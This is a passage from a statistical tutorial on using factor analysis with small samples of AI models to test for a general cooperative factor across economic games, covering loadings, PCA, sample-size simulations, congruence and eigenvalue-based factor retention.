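# Factor analysis with few units: what twenty to fifty AI models can show about a general cooperative factor

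## Factor analysis with AI models as the units

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many scores with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to study intelligence, and most of its later users have also studied people. It also works on any other units that have several scores each, including AI models. A researcher gives a set of language models the same tests and examines whether a few underlying traits account for the differences in their scores. One candidate trait is a general tendency to cooperate.

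The data for such a study form a table with AI models as rows and games as columns. Each cell holds a score, such as the share of rounds in which that AI model cooperated. The games come from experimental economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to send back. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, built such a table from 25 AI models and 38 games. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and scored 0.03 on an index of trust, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and scored 0.66.

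A general cooperative factor would mean that this pattern holds across the whole table, so that an AI model that cooperates more than the others in one game tends to do so in the rest. The factor would explain differences between AI models, so if every model cooperated 90 per cent of the time in every game, there would be no cooperative factor, even though all of them would be very cooperative. Some of Affonso's columns come fairly close to this. Coordination rates lay between 0.62 and 0.85 for all 25 AI models, and varied much less than cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma.

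### The one-factor equation

Rescale each column so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1. With one factor, the score of AI model $i$ in game $j$ is then

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the AI model's standing on the factor, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The loading $\lambda_j$ depends on the game and is the same for every AI model. The unique part $u_{ij}$ is the rest of the score. We assume that the unique parts do not correlate with the factor, and that the unique parts of different games do not correlate with each other. Scores on two games can therefore correlate only because both depend on $f$. Without these assumptions, the equation would fit any set of scores.

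Take two games with loadings 0.8 and 0.5. Since both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of their product:

$$E[(0.8f+u_1)(0.5f+u_2)] = 0.8 \times 0.5\,E[f^2] + 0.8\,E[f u_2] + 0.5\,E[f u_1] + E[u_1 u_2]$$

The last three terms are zero by assumption and $E[f^2]$ is 1, so the correlation is 0.40. Multiplying the first score by $f$ and averaging gives 0.8. So with one factor and standardized scores, a loading is the correlation between the factor and an indicator (a measured score, such as the cooperation rate in one game).

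Squaring the loading gives the indicator's communality, the share of its variance that the factor explains. This is 0.64 for the first game and 0.25 for the second. The remaining 0.36 and 0.75 are unique variance. Part of this comes from behavior specific to the game, such as a habit of splitting money equally that shows up only when there is money to split. The other part is measurement error, chance variation that would average out over more runs.

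A researcher has to work out the loadings from the correlations, and two games are too few for this. A correlation of 0.40 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, or from two loadings of about 0.63. Adding a third game gives three correlations, which are enough to determine the loadings. If the three loadings are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the third game correlates at 0.48 with the first and 0.30 with the second. The first game's squared loading is then 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64, which matches its loading of 0.8.

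A general factor is one on which all or nearly all indicators load with the same sign. The choice of sign is arbitrary because flipping the factor flips every loading, but before comparing signs the researcher must reverse any score on which a high value means selfishness, such as the share that an AI model demands in a bargaining game. The equation doesn't show what $f$ is. The correlations could come from a disposition to cooperate or from a shared way of reading the instructions of text-based games.

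### Exploratory, confirmatory and principal component analysis

Exploratory factor analysis (EFA) estimates the loading of every indicator on every factor without a pattern fixed in advance. Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, describe its goal as finding a limited number of latent variables responsible for the observed variances and covariances. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) tests how well the correlations fit a pattern the researcher specified beforehand, for example that public goods games load on a cooperative factor and auctions do not. With a single factor and every loading free, the two methods estimate the same equation. They differ only when there are several factors or when theory rules out some loadings. The abbreviation CFA can be confusing because de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common factor analysis versus principal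 component analysis*, use it for common factor analysis, which in their paper is an exploratory method.

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no term for unique variance, though it is often treated as a form of factor analysis. The two methods handle the diagonal of the correlation matrix differently. Each diagonal entry is 1, the correlation of a score with itself. In a factor model, the loadings have to account only for the communality, and unique variance makes up the rest of the 1. In the common procedure that de Winter and Dodou describe, the program guesses each communality and replaces the 1s with the guesses. It then extracts loadings from this matrix, computes new communalities from them, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. PCA keeps the 1s on the diagonal. Its first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance, and the component's eigenvalue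 is the amount captured.

What this does to the loadings is easy to see with four games that each load 0.5 on one factor. Every pair correlates at 0.25. The first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, which is 44 per cent of the total variance of 4, and each game loads √(1.75/4) = 0.66 on it. The factor explains only 25 per cent. The surplus is unique variance: a weighted sum of four scores contains the unique part of each score along with what they share. For $p$ games with equal factor loadings $l_F$ on a single factor, and leaving sampling error aside, the formula that de Winter and Dodou adapt from the psychometrician Keith Widaman gives the component loading as

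$$l_C = \sqrt{l_F^2 + \frac{1 - l_F^2}{p}}$$

| Loading on the factor | PCA loading, 4 games | PCA loading, 10 games | PCA loading, 38 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

So PCA overstates a weak factor most when there are few games, and with 38 equally good games the choice of method hardly matters. This partly explains why experienced users disagree about PCA. Arthur Jensen, who studied general intelligence, often ran both methods on the same data and found almost no difference. Wayne Velicer and Douglas Jackson preferred PCA, partly because it never produces impossible results such as a communality above 1, and partly because the data determine component scores uniquely, whereas factor scores are not unique even when the loadings are. Critics replied that Velicer's simulations had used large, clean sets of variables,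 36 in one case.

Real games are unlikely to have equal loadings, and PCA and factor analysis differ more when loadings are unequal. De Winter and Dodou report an example from Widaman in which two factors correlated at 0.5 and each had loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. PCA gave loadings of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.71, which makes the weakest indicator look nearly as good as the best, and a correlation of 0.32 between the two dimensions. In their own simulations, de Winter and Dodou found that PCA loadings were higher and more stable than factor loadings. But when the true loadings were unequal, or the analysis kept too many or too few dimensions, the PCA loadings matched the true loadings less closely.

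A factor model also suits a hypothesis about cooperation in general better than principal component analysis (PCA) does. If the one-factor equation holds for 38 games, it holds with the same loadings for any ten of them. Principal components change whenever someone adds or drops a game, so they describe only the games in the table. Studies do not always distinguish the two methods. For example, the figure that Affonso labels as a factor analysis plots PCA loadings.

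### The cooperative phenotype in people

The idea of a general cooperative factor comes from research on humans. In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand proposed that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a stable inclination to give something up to benefit others. *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the evidence. In the 2014 study, 576 people made four cooperative decisions, one round each: how much to give away in a dictator game, how much to send and how much to return in a trust game, and how much to put into a common pool in a public goods game. They also played games in which they could punish others. An exploratory factor analysis put the cooperative decisions on one factor and the punishments on another.

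A year earlier, Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, had observed the same people in two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game, a dictator game and a faith game. They left several months between games so that people would be less likely to carry one decision over into the next, and reported strong consistency. Behrens (2020), in *Physiological synchrony in the context of cooperation*, summarizes that study but makes an exception of the dictator game.

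The correlations behind such findings are modest. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Among 582 Americans, giving in the dictator game correlated with public goods contributions at 0.31, which they describe as close to the figure in the 2014 study. The same correlation was 0.22 in Norway, 0.12 in Sweden and 0.13 in Austria. In Norway, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlated at 0.13 with public goods contributions and at 0.05 with dictator game giving, and the 0.05 correlation was not distinguishable from zero.

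Applying the three-game calculation above to the three Norwegian correlations gives loadings of about 0.80 for the public goods game, 0.28 for the dictator game and 0.16 for the prisoner's dilemma. But the 0.80 depends on the correlation between the other two games, which is only 0.045 before rounding. 915 people played those two games, and the correlation's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.11. If the correlation were 0.10, the public goods loading would be 0.54. If it were 0.02, the squared loading would be 1.44, which is impossible. Nine hundred people are too few to estimate a loading precisely from three games that correlate this weakly.

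McAuliffe and colleagues used fewer people and more measurements. Their 276 participants played six rounds of each of three decisions, because one round per game cannot separate a general factor from factors specific to each game. The general factor was moderately associated with altruism, trust and trustworthiness, as rated by the participants and their acquaintances. When 200 of the participants returned for a second session, the general factor from that session did not significantly predict the ratings. A general factor therefore appeared both times, but it may not have been the same trait. The paper also raises the possibility that people respond to what the games have in common, such as windfall money and anonymous partners, in which case the correlations would be weak evidence about cooperation elsewhere. This concern seems at least as serious for AI models, which are usually given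 every game as a short text prompt with payoffs.

Behrens tested how far the consistency extends across tasks. Seventy-four people, a small sample for this literature, completed three versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three tasks that were more natural, all face to face. A PCA gave one component for the dilemmas and a second for helping and group decision-making, while joint puzzle-solving loaded on neither.

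### Why there are so few AI models

It is also about three times the size of Affonso's. Even 25 AI models is a large number for the field. Affonso notes that earlier studies of strategic behaviour typically tested three to seven.

Frontier AI models are scarce because training one costs so much that only a handful of companies do it. Affonso's 25 AI models came from seven developers, and 20 of them came from OpenAI (eight), Anthropic (six) and Google (six). Some are near-duplicates, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its extended reasoning mode. Developers also withdraw older models, and outsiders cannot retest those whose weights were never published, so a researcher cannot build up a sample over the years the way a psychologist can by recruiting more people. Public repositories hold many thousands of AI models, but most are fine-tuned, merged or compressed variants of a few base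 models, and a thousand variants of one base model carry far less information than a thousand unrelated models. Much weaker AI models could enlarge the sample, but some of them will fail to follow the rules of any game, which can produce correlations across the whole table that have nothing to do with cooperation.

The design of the games also makes it harder to include many AI models. If every AI model plays every other, the number of pairings grows with the square of N, so 16 AI models make 120 pairs and 50 would make 1,225. Affonso ran the full tournament for 16 mostly cheaper AI models, with five trials per cell. The nine frontier systems played only against fixed strategies, once per cell.

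Correlations estimated from so few models are imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.40 among 576 people has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.47. Among 25 AI models, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.69. This calculation assumes the models are independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

Geneticists who study inbred strains of animals also work with few units. They treat the strain as the unit, and Preacher and MacCallum note that they typically have fewer than 30 strains and sometimes fewer than 10. But their scores are accurate, because each one is an average over many animals. Scores for AI models can be accurate for the same reason. A researcher can run the same AI model through the same game hundreds of times and reduce the measurement error in its cooperation rate to close to zero, although the number of rows stays at 25.

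The phrase "general cooperative factor" tends to combine several claims that are worth separating when there are so few models. The weakest is that the scores share something, meaning that the correlations among games are larger than chance alone would produce in a sample this small. A stronger claim is that one factor is enough. One factor predicts a correlation of 0.40 between the two games with loadings 0.8 and 0.5. If they correlated at 0.60 instead, something else they share would have to account for the remaining 0.20, and enough leftovers like this would call for a second factor.

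The most ambitious claim is that the result holds for untested AI models, including future ones. Affonso's figures give some reason for caution. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Average cooperation can change this much while the loadings stay the same, so the figures are not evidence against a stable factor. But they do mean that a change in training can shift cooperation a great deal within a few generations, and researchers would have to check again, on the new models, whether it shifts in all the games together.

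## How communality and the number of games per factor set the minimum sample

A factor analysis starts from the correlations among games, and with a few dozen AI models each of those correlations is uncertain. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that shows by how much. It turns a correlation $r$ into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the units are independent and the scores roughly normal, $z$ is close to normally distributed over repeated samples, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{N-3}$. For a correlation of 0.40 among 30 AI models, $z$ is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.192, so the 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from 0.046 to 0.801. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.66.

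| N | 95 per cent interval around an observed 0.40 | Smallest correlation distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.05 to 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.05 to 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.20 |

Reigstad and colleagues found correlations of 0.05 to 0.31 between people's choices in different games. If the correlations were that size for AI models, a study of 30 models would miss most of them. It would also find some that do not exist. With 38 games there are 703 pairs, and if the games had nothing in common, about 35 pairs would still pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance.

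A factor analysis estimates its loadings from all 703 correlations together, so the loadings can be more precise than any one correlation. The gain in precision depends mainly on the communalities.

### How chance correlations get into the loadings

MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, worked out where the sampling error in a factor analysis comes from. Their argument covers any number of factors, but one is enough to follow it. Write the unique part of a score as $\theta_j e_{ij}$, where $e_{ij}$ has variance 1 and $\theta_j = \sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}$ is the unique loading. The one-factor equation becomes

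$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \theta_j e_{ij}$$

The loadings are weights that apply to every AI model alike, so the true loadings are the same in any sample as in the population. Only the standings on the factor and the unique parts differ from one sample to the next. If $s$ stands for a covariance in the sample, the covariance between games $j$ and $k$ is

$$c_{jk} = \lambda_j\lambda_k\, s_{ff} + \lambda_j\theta_k\, s_{f e_k} + \lambda_k\theta_j\, s_{f e_j} + \theta_j\theta_k\, s_{e_j e_k}$$

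In the population, $s_{ff}$ is 1 and the other three covariances are 0, which leaves $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, the product of the loadings. In a sample, those three covariances are almost never exactly 0. For example, the AI models that split money equally in one game may happen to be the ones that bid high in an auction, for unrelated reasons. The analysis still assumes that these covariances are 0, so the program changes the loadings to absorb them. If the covariances happened to be 0 in the sample, and $s_{ff}$ and the variances of the unique parts were 1, even a small sample would give the exact population loadings.

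The chance correlation between two unrelated variables is typically $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.19 for 30 AI models. The equation multiplies the chance correlation between two games' unique parts by their unique loadings, $\theta_j\theta_k$. When both games load 0.9 on the factor, $\theta_j\theta_k$ is 0.19, and the chance correlation adds only about 0.035 to a true correlation of 0.81. When both load 0.5, $\theta_j\theta_k$ is 0.75, and the same chance correlation adds about 0.14 to a true correlation of 0.25.

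The terms that link the factor with a unique part also shrink as the loadings rise. When the sample scores are scaled to a variance of 1, the weight on each of these terms is about $\lambda\theta^3$ for two games with equal loadings, which is 0.32 when the loadings are 0.5 and 0.07 when they are 0.9. The last column below includes every source of error and comes from the usual large-sample formula, $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{N-1}$, where $\rho$ is the true correlation.

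| Loading of both games | True correlation | Typical error from the unique parts alone, N = 30 | Typical error of the whole correlation, N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.095 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.139 | 0.174 |

With loadings of 0.9, a correlation is typically off by 8 per cent of its true value. With loadings of 0.5, the true correlation is 0.25 and the typical error is 70 per cent of that. Reducing that error to 8 per cent would take about 2,200 AI models. This is why MacCallum and colleagues reject the idea of a single minimum N. Sample size matters a great deal when communalities are low, but much less as they rise.

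### What more games can do

A chance correlation between the unique parts of two games distorts only the correlation between those two games. With three games, one such error can badly distort a loading, because each loading depends on just three correlations. Suppose all three true loadings are 0.5. Every true correlation is then 0.25, and the calculation from the previous section gives the first game a squared loading of 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 0.25. At N = 30, the correlation in the denominator could easily come out at 0.08, which would raise the squared loading to 0.78. With ten games, each game has nine correlations with the others, and errors that affect one pair at a time largely cancel out.

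The chance correlation between a game's unique part and the factor pushes all of that game's correlations in the same direction, so it does not cancel out however many other games there are. Suppose a study had so many games that the researcher knew every AI model's standing on the factor exactly. A loading would then be an ordinary correlation between a game and the factor, and Fisher's interval would apply to it. With 30 AI models, that interval would run from 0.17 to 0.73 for a loading of 0.5 and from 0.80 to 0.95 for a loading of 0.9, and adding more games could not narrow it.

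MacCallum and colleagues simulated three factors with 10 and 20 indicators. The larger set did better, but the difference was negligible unless the communalities were low. In simulations with communalities of 0.8 to 0.9, Preacher and MacCallum found almost no difference between 10, 25 and 40 variables. They advise that if recovery of the factors is poor, more variables are unlikely to help.

The extra games also have to measure the factor well. MacCallum and colleagues warn that adding indicators with low communalities makes recovery of the factor worse. A researcher with eight games that clearly involve cooperation would gain little from adding ten auctions.

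Reducing the number of factors helps more reliably, because twelve games can provide twelve indicators of one factor or about six for each of two. A researcher cannot choose the true number of factors, but can choose games that are likely to share one. In this respect, a single general cooperative factor is the easiest hypothesis to test with a small sample.

### The old rules of thumb

MacCallum and colleagues collected the fixed minimum sample sizes that textbooks used to give. Richard Gorsuch and Paul Kline recommended at least 100 units, J. P. Guilford 200 and Raymond Cattell 250. Andrew Comrey and Howard Lee graded a sample of 100 as poor, 300 as good and 1,000 or more as excellent. Other rules used the ratio of units to indicators. Cattell wanted a ratio between 3 and 6, Gorsuch at least 5, and Brian Everitt at least 10. A study with 38 games would need 380 AI models under Everitt's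 rule and 114 under Cattell's lower limit. Affonso's full set of 25 AI models and 38 games has a ratio of 0.66.

Most of these rules came from personal experience, with little evidence behind them. The ratio rules can also be met by making a study worse. With 30 AI models, dropping all but three games raises the ratio of models to games to 10 and satisfies Everitt's rule, even though three games give the least stable loadings.

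Two studies of real questionnaires had already cast doubt on the rules by drawing small subsamples from large data sets and comparing their factors with those from the full data. Paul Barrett and Paul Kline had data from 491 people on 16 personality scales, and a subsample of 48 people was enough for good agreement with the full results. With a 90-item questionnaire they needed 112. Willem Arrindell and Jan van der Ende needed 78 people for a 20-item fear questionnaire and 100 for one with 76 items, so almost four times as many items required only 28 per cent more people. MacCallum and colleagues conclude that these data sets must have had fairly high communalities and well-defined factors.

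### What the simulations found

In a simulation the researcher chooses the population loadings, draws many samples from that population, factor-analyzes each sample and compares the estimated loadings with the true ones. Most of these studies measure the agreement with the congruence coefficient. For true loadings $\lambda_j$ and estimated loadings $\hat\lambda_j$ on one factor, it is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \hat\lambda_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \,\sum_j \hat\lambda_j^2}}$$

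The congruence coefficient equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. With several factors, researchers average the coefficient over the factors. In a personal communication, the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker suggested rating values of at least 0.98 as excellent, 0.92 to 0.98 as good, 0.82 to 0.92 as borderline, 0.68 to 0.82 as poor, and anything lower as terrible. Later simulations adopted his bands.

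MacCallum and colleagues built nine populations by combining three ranges of communality (0.6 to 0.8, 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.2 to 0.4) with three designs (10 indicators and three factors, 20 indicators and three factors, and 20 indicators and seven factors). They drew 100 samples of each size (60, 100, 200 and 400 units) from each population. Communality accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in congruence, sample size for 15 per cent and the design for 11 per cent. With three factors and communalities in either of the two higher ranges, average congruence reached 0.92 with 60 units, the smallest sample they tried. When communalities are low, they recommend well over 100 units if there are few factors with six or seven indicators each, and at least 300 if there are three or four indicators per factor.

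Some analyses in the simulation produced no usable result because the estimates either did not converge or implied a communality above 1. At N = 60, with 10 indicators, three factors and low communalities, a quarter of the samples failed in one of these ways. With 20 indicators, seven factors and low communalities, 96 per cent failed. When communalities were high, every three-factor sample produced a usable result.

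The factor model was exactly true in all nine populations, but it will not be exactly true in any real one. AI models, for example, may respond to the wording of a prompt, the size of the payoffs or the order of the options, and each of these can add a little to the correlations. To represent minor influences like these, *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 2001), a second article, added 180 minor factors to the populations, so that the main factors fitted well, fairly or poorly. The quality of fit accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in congruence.

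This is because minor influences are present in the population too, and on average they distort the population and sample loadings equally. This is reassuring only about sampling error. If the prompt format shifts the population loadings, a large sample will accurately recover the shifted loadings.

MacCallum and colleagues also drew samples from real data on 55,085 people with developmental disabilities, which they treated as a population, and found the same pattern. They raised the average communality in these data from 0.58 to 0.79 by adding related items in pairs. A researcher could similarly average the scores from two similar games, but would then have fewer indicators.

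Neither simulation went below 60 units. Preacher and MacCallum tested samples of 10, 20, 30 and 50, with two or four factors and the high communalities they expected for inbred strains of animals. Recovery was good in most conditions but fell sharply below about 20 units. With communality held constant, sample size accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in congruence. They extracted the factors by repeatedly re-estimating the communalities, partly because the maximum likelihood method inverts the correlation matrix, which is impossible when there are more variables than units. A study of 25 AI models and 38 games cannot use maximum likelihood for the same reason.

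In 2009, de Winter, Dodou and Wieringa published a simulation study of samples below 50. They varied the loadings, the number of factors and the number of variables, then added small distortions such as correlated factors and unequal loadings. Brooks, Pokoo and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Loadings in Scale Development*, summarize the study's guidelines as stressing high communalities and many items per factor. The MATLAB files are public in the dataset *Supplementary materials for the article* (de Winter and Dodou, 2019).

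*Recommended Sample Size for Conducting Exploratory Factor Analysis on Dichotomous Data* (Pearson and Mundfrom, 2010) gives the most detailed set of minimums for one and two factors. It adapts a 2005 study by Mundfrom, Shaw and Ke, using the same 180 combinations of communality, number of factors and variables per factor, but gives every variable only two values, such as cooperate and defect. For each combination, Pearson and Mundfrom generated 100 populations and increased N until at least 95 passed. A population passed if 95 per cent of its samples exceeded the required congruence. This is much stricter than requiring an average congruence of 0.92.

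The table shows their results for variables split half and half between the two values, together with the nearest results from the other simulations.

| Simulation | Factors | Indicators | Communalities | N for congruence of 0.92 | N for congruence of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and Mundfrom | 1 | 6 | 0.6–0.8 | 28 | 75 |
| | 1 | 8 | 0.6–0.8 | 23 | 60 |
| | 1 | 12 | 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 50 |
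| | 1 | 6 | 0.2–0.8 | 75 | 250 |
| | 1 | 8 | 0.2–0.8 | 50 | 150 |
| | 1 | 12 | 0.2–0.8 | 55 | 170 |
| | 2 | 12 | 0.6–0.8 | 85 | 250 |
| | 2 | 24 | 0.6–0.8 | 60 | 160 |
| | 2 | 24 | 0.2–0.8 | 140 | 440 |
| Preacher and MacCallum | 2 | 10, 25 or 40 | 0.8–0.9 | sharp decline below about 20 | – |
| MacCallum and colleagues | 3 | 10 or 20 | 0.2–0.8 or 0.6–0.8 | 60 (smallest tested; average congruence) | – |

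Small differences within the table mean little. With communalities of 0.2 to 0.8, the minimum sample for 0.92 with one factor was 90 for seven indicators, 50 for eight and 65 for nine. With two factors, it fell from 380 for twelve indicators to 180 for fourteen. The broad pattern is clearer. For one factor, going from high to mixed communalities at least doubled the minimum, while going from 6 to 12 good indicators lowered it only from 28 to 20.

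These minimums are probably somewhat too high for cooperation rates measured over many rounds, because they are based on two-valued data. Splitting a score into two values loses information. If two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.70, splitting both at the median reduces the correlation to 0.49, so the analysis works with lower communalities than those in the table. Pearson and Mundfrom regard their figures as an upper limit for data with more than two values. The figures are better suited to a study that records a single choice per game.

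The required sample size therefore depends heavily on the games' communalities. When all games load equally on one factor, each game's communality equals the average correlation among the games. The human correlations of 0.05 to 0.31 would put the games in or below the lowest communality range, where even a hundred units may be too few. A sample of 30 AI models is adequate only if AI models are much more consistent across games than people are.

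Averaging each cooperation rate over many runs does not guarantee high communalities, because reliability only sets an upper limit on them. An AI model's rate in the ultimatum game could be accurate to within 1 per cent and still mainly reflect how that model handles ultimatum games.

MacCallum and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't know the communalities in advance should run the analysis, then use the estimated communalities to judge whether the sample was large enough. This is hard to do with 30 AI models, because the Fisher interval around a loading of 0.5 runs from 0.17 to 0.73, which corresponds to communalities from 0.03 to 0.53. A game with a low communality can therefore appear to have a fairly high one, and researchers can conclude that the sample was large enough when it wasn't.

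### What a congruence of 0.92 leaves open

If four games have true loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on a factor, and the analysis estimates them as 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the two best measures of the factor look like the two worst. The congruence coefficient is still (4 × 0.48) / 2.00 = 0.96, which counts as good on Tucker's scale.

This happens because the coefficient, unlike a correlation, does not subtract the average loading first. The correlation between these two sets of loadings is −1. When all loadings are positive, two sets can differ a lot in detail and still have a congruence close to 1.

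Guessing, without any data, that all four games have the same loading gives a congruence of 0.99. In the one-factor populations, if each communality value is equally common and the scores have not yet been split in two, guessing equal loadings gives a congruence of 0.998 when communalities range from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.978 when they range from 0.2 to 0.8. So a sample can meet the 0.92 standard with loadings that are less accurate than this guess.

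The congruence bands are loose. If the true loadings are about 0.7 and the errors are not systematically related to them, a congruence of 0.92 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.30 in each loading, and 0.98 to about 0.14. In the table, 28 AI models are enough to reach 0.92 with six good games, but reaching 0.98 requires 75.

The coefficient is more informative about whether a factor is general. If eight games all have true loadings of 0.7, but the estimated loadings are equal on four games and zero on the other four, the congruence is 0.71, near the bottom of Tucker's "poor" band. It is also 0.71 if only four games truly load, all equally, and the estimated loadings are equal on all eight. A high congruence in a simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that samples of that size can separate a factor that covers all the games from one that covers half of them. It is of almost no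 use for choosing the three games that would make the best short test of cooperation.

This also affects the comparison between one and two factors. When each of two factors covers half of the games, equal loadings on every game no longer score well, so a congruence of 0.92 is harder to reach. Part of the increase in the minimum sample, from 20 units for one factor with 12 games to 85 for two factors, may therefore come from the congruence measure itself. Preacher and MacCallum's results also suggest this, since the number of factors accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in congruence but only 3 per cent of the variation in the root mean squared difference between true and estimated loadings.

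Outside simulations, nobody knows the true loadings, so researchers use the coefficient to compare two samples. A study might report that the loadings among OpenAI's models and among Anthropic's models have a congruence of 0.95. A value that high would be unremarkable if all the loadings are positive. The correlation between the two sets of loadings, or the typical difference between them, would show much better whether the same games measure the factor best in both groups.

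### Independent units, normal scores and a known number of factors

Every simulation in the table draws its units independently, so a sample of related AI models has to be larger than the minimums suggest.

The simulations also draw scores from a normal distribution, though Pearson and Mundfrom then split them into two values. Cooperation rates must lie between 0 and 1, and some AI models, such as GPT-5 Nano, have rates close to one of those limits. Pearson and Mundfrom's results give some indication of how lopsided scores can affect the minimum sample. When 80 per cent of the units had one value and 20 per cent the other, the minimum rose from 28 to 55 for six good indicators of one factor, and from 20 to 45 for twelve.

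A single unusual AI model can distort a correlation more in a small sample than in a large one. Suppose that 29 AI models have unrelated scores on two games, and that one more model misreads the rules of both and scores four standard deviations above the mean of the others in each. That model alone produces a correlation of 0.35. Among 576 people, one such person would produce a correlation of 0.03. A model that misreads every game can raise all the correlations in this way and create what looks like a general factor. With so few models, a researcher can check for this by leaving out each one in turn and repeating the analysis.

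Brooks and colleagues relaxed two of the usual assumptions by simulating items with whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and including some that loaded on two dimensions or on none. They drew 10,000 samples for each condition, with 30 to 120 units, 8 to 36 items and two or three dimensions. They compared PCA with a simpler method for finding the faulty items, in which the researcher decides in advance which items belong together, averages each group and correlates every item with every average. With about 50 to 60 units, the simpler method identified faulty items better than PCA in most conditions. But if items correlated only 0.1 more strongly with their own group than with the others, both methods made too many errors in the smallest samples.

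The simpler method would suit games that theory already sorts into groups, such as social dilemmas and auctions. But each game is correlated with an average that includes the game itself, which raises the correlation. If five games correlate with one another at 0.4 and a sixth is unrelated to all of them, the sixth still correlates at 0.27 with the average of the six. Leaving each game out of its own average would remove this effect.

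Brooks and colleagues still gave their analysis the correct number of dimensions, and the other simulations in the table used the correct number of factors. A researcher with real games has to estimate that number from the same small sample. MacCallum and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. They expected the number of factors to be clear wherever the loadings were recovered accurately, because anything else would seem contradictory, but they did not test this.

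## Deciding how many factors there are with thirty AI models

The claim that one factor is enough depends on getting the number of factors right. Most methods for choosing that number start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If scores on ten games are uncorrelated, all ten population eigenvalues are exactly 1. A factor that several games share raises one eigenvalue above 1 and lowers others, because the eigenvalues always sum to the number of games. But in a sample of 30 AI models, chance alone also produces eigenvalues well above 1.

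### Why unrelated games produce large eigenvalues

The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the sum of all its squared entries. With ten games, the ten 1s on the diagonal contribute 10. The other 90 entries are correlations between games. If the games are unrelated and the scores roughly normal, the squares of these correlations average $1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of AI models. For 30 models, the expected total is 10 + 90/29 = 13.1. The ten eigenvalues then average 1 and their squares average 1.31, so their standard deviation is about 0.56 and some must lie far from 1.

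The mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far they spread when both the number of units and the number of variables are large. *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) gives the limits of this range for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In the notation used here, they are

$$\sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{p/N}\right)^2$$

For unrelated standardized scores, $\sigma^2$ is 1, so the upper limit, or edge, for 10 games and 30 AI models is $(1 + \sqrt{10/30})^2 = 2.49$.

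| Games | N = 20 | N = 30 | N = 50 | N = 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.98 | 1.73 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 2.49 | 2.09 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 2.66 | 1.41 |
| 38 | 5.66 | 4.52 | 3.50 | 1.58 |

The last column has the sample size of the 2014 cooperative phenotype study. With that many people, an eigenvalue of 2 among ten scores would be strong evidence that the scores share something, but with 30 AI models it would be unremarkable.

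An old rule, usually named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should capture more variance than a single score does. This works in a population, where unrelated scores have no eigenvalues above 1. In a sample, their eigenvalues vary around an average of 1, so some always exceed it. With 10 unrelated games and 30 AI models, about four do, and following the rule means keeping about four factors when there are none.

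The rule is even less useful when there are more games than AI models. With 25 AI models and 38 games, at most 24 eigenvalues can differ from zero. They still sum to 38, so those 24 average 1.58 whatever the games measure.

### Parallel analysis

The psychologist John Horn proposed a better comparison in 1965. Instead of comparing each eigenvalue with 1, parallel analysis compares it with eigenvalues from random data of the same size. In Horn's own example, with 65 variables and 297 people, 16 eigenvalues exceeded 1 but only 9 exceeded their random counterparts. The usual procedure has five steps:

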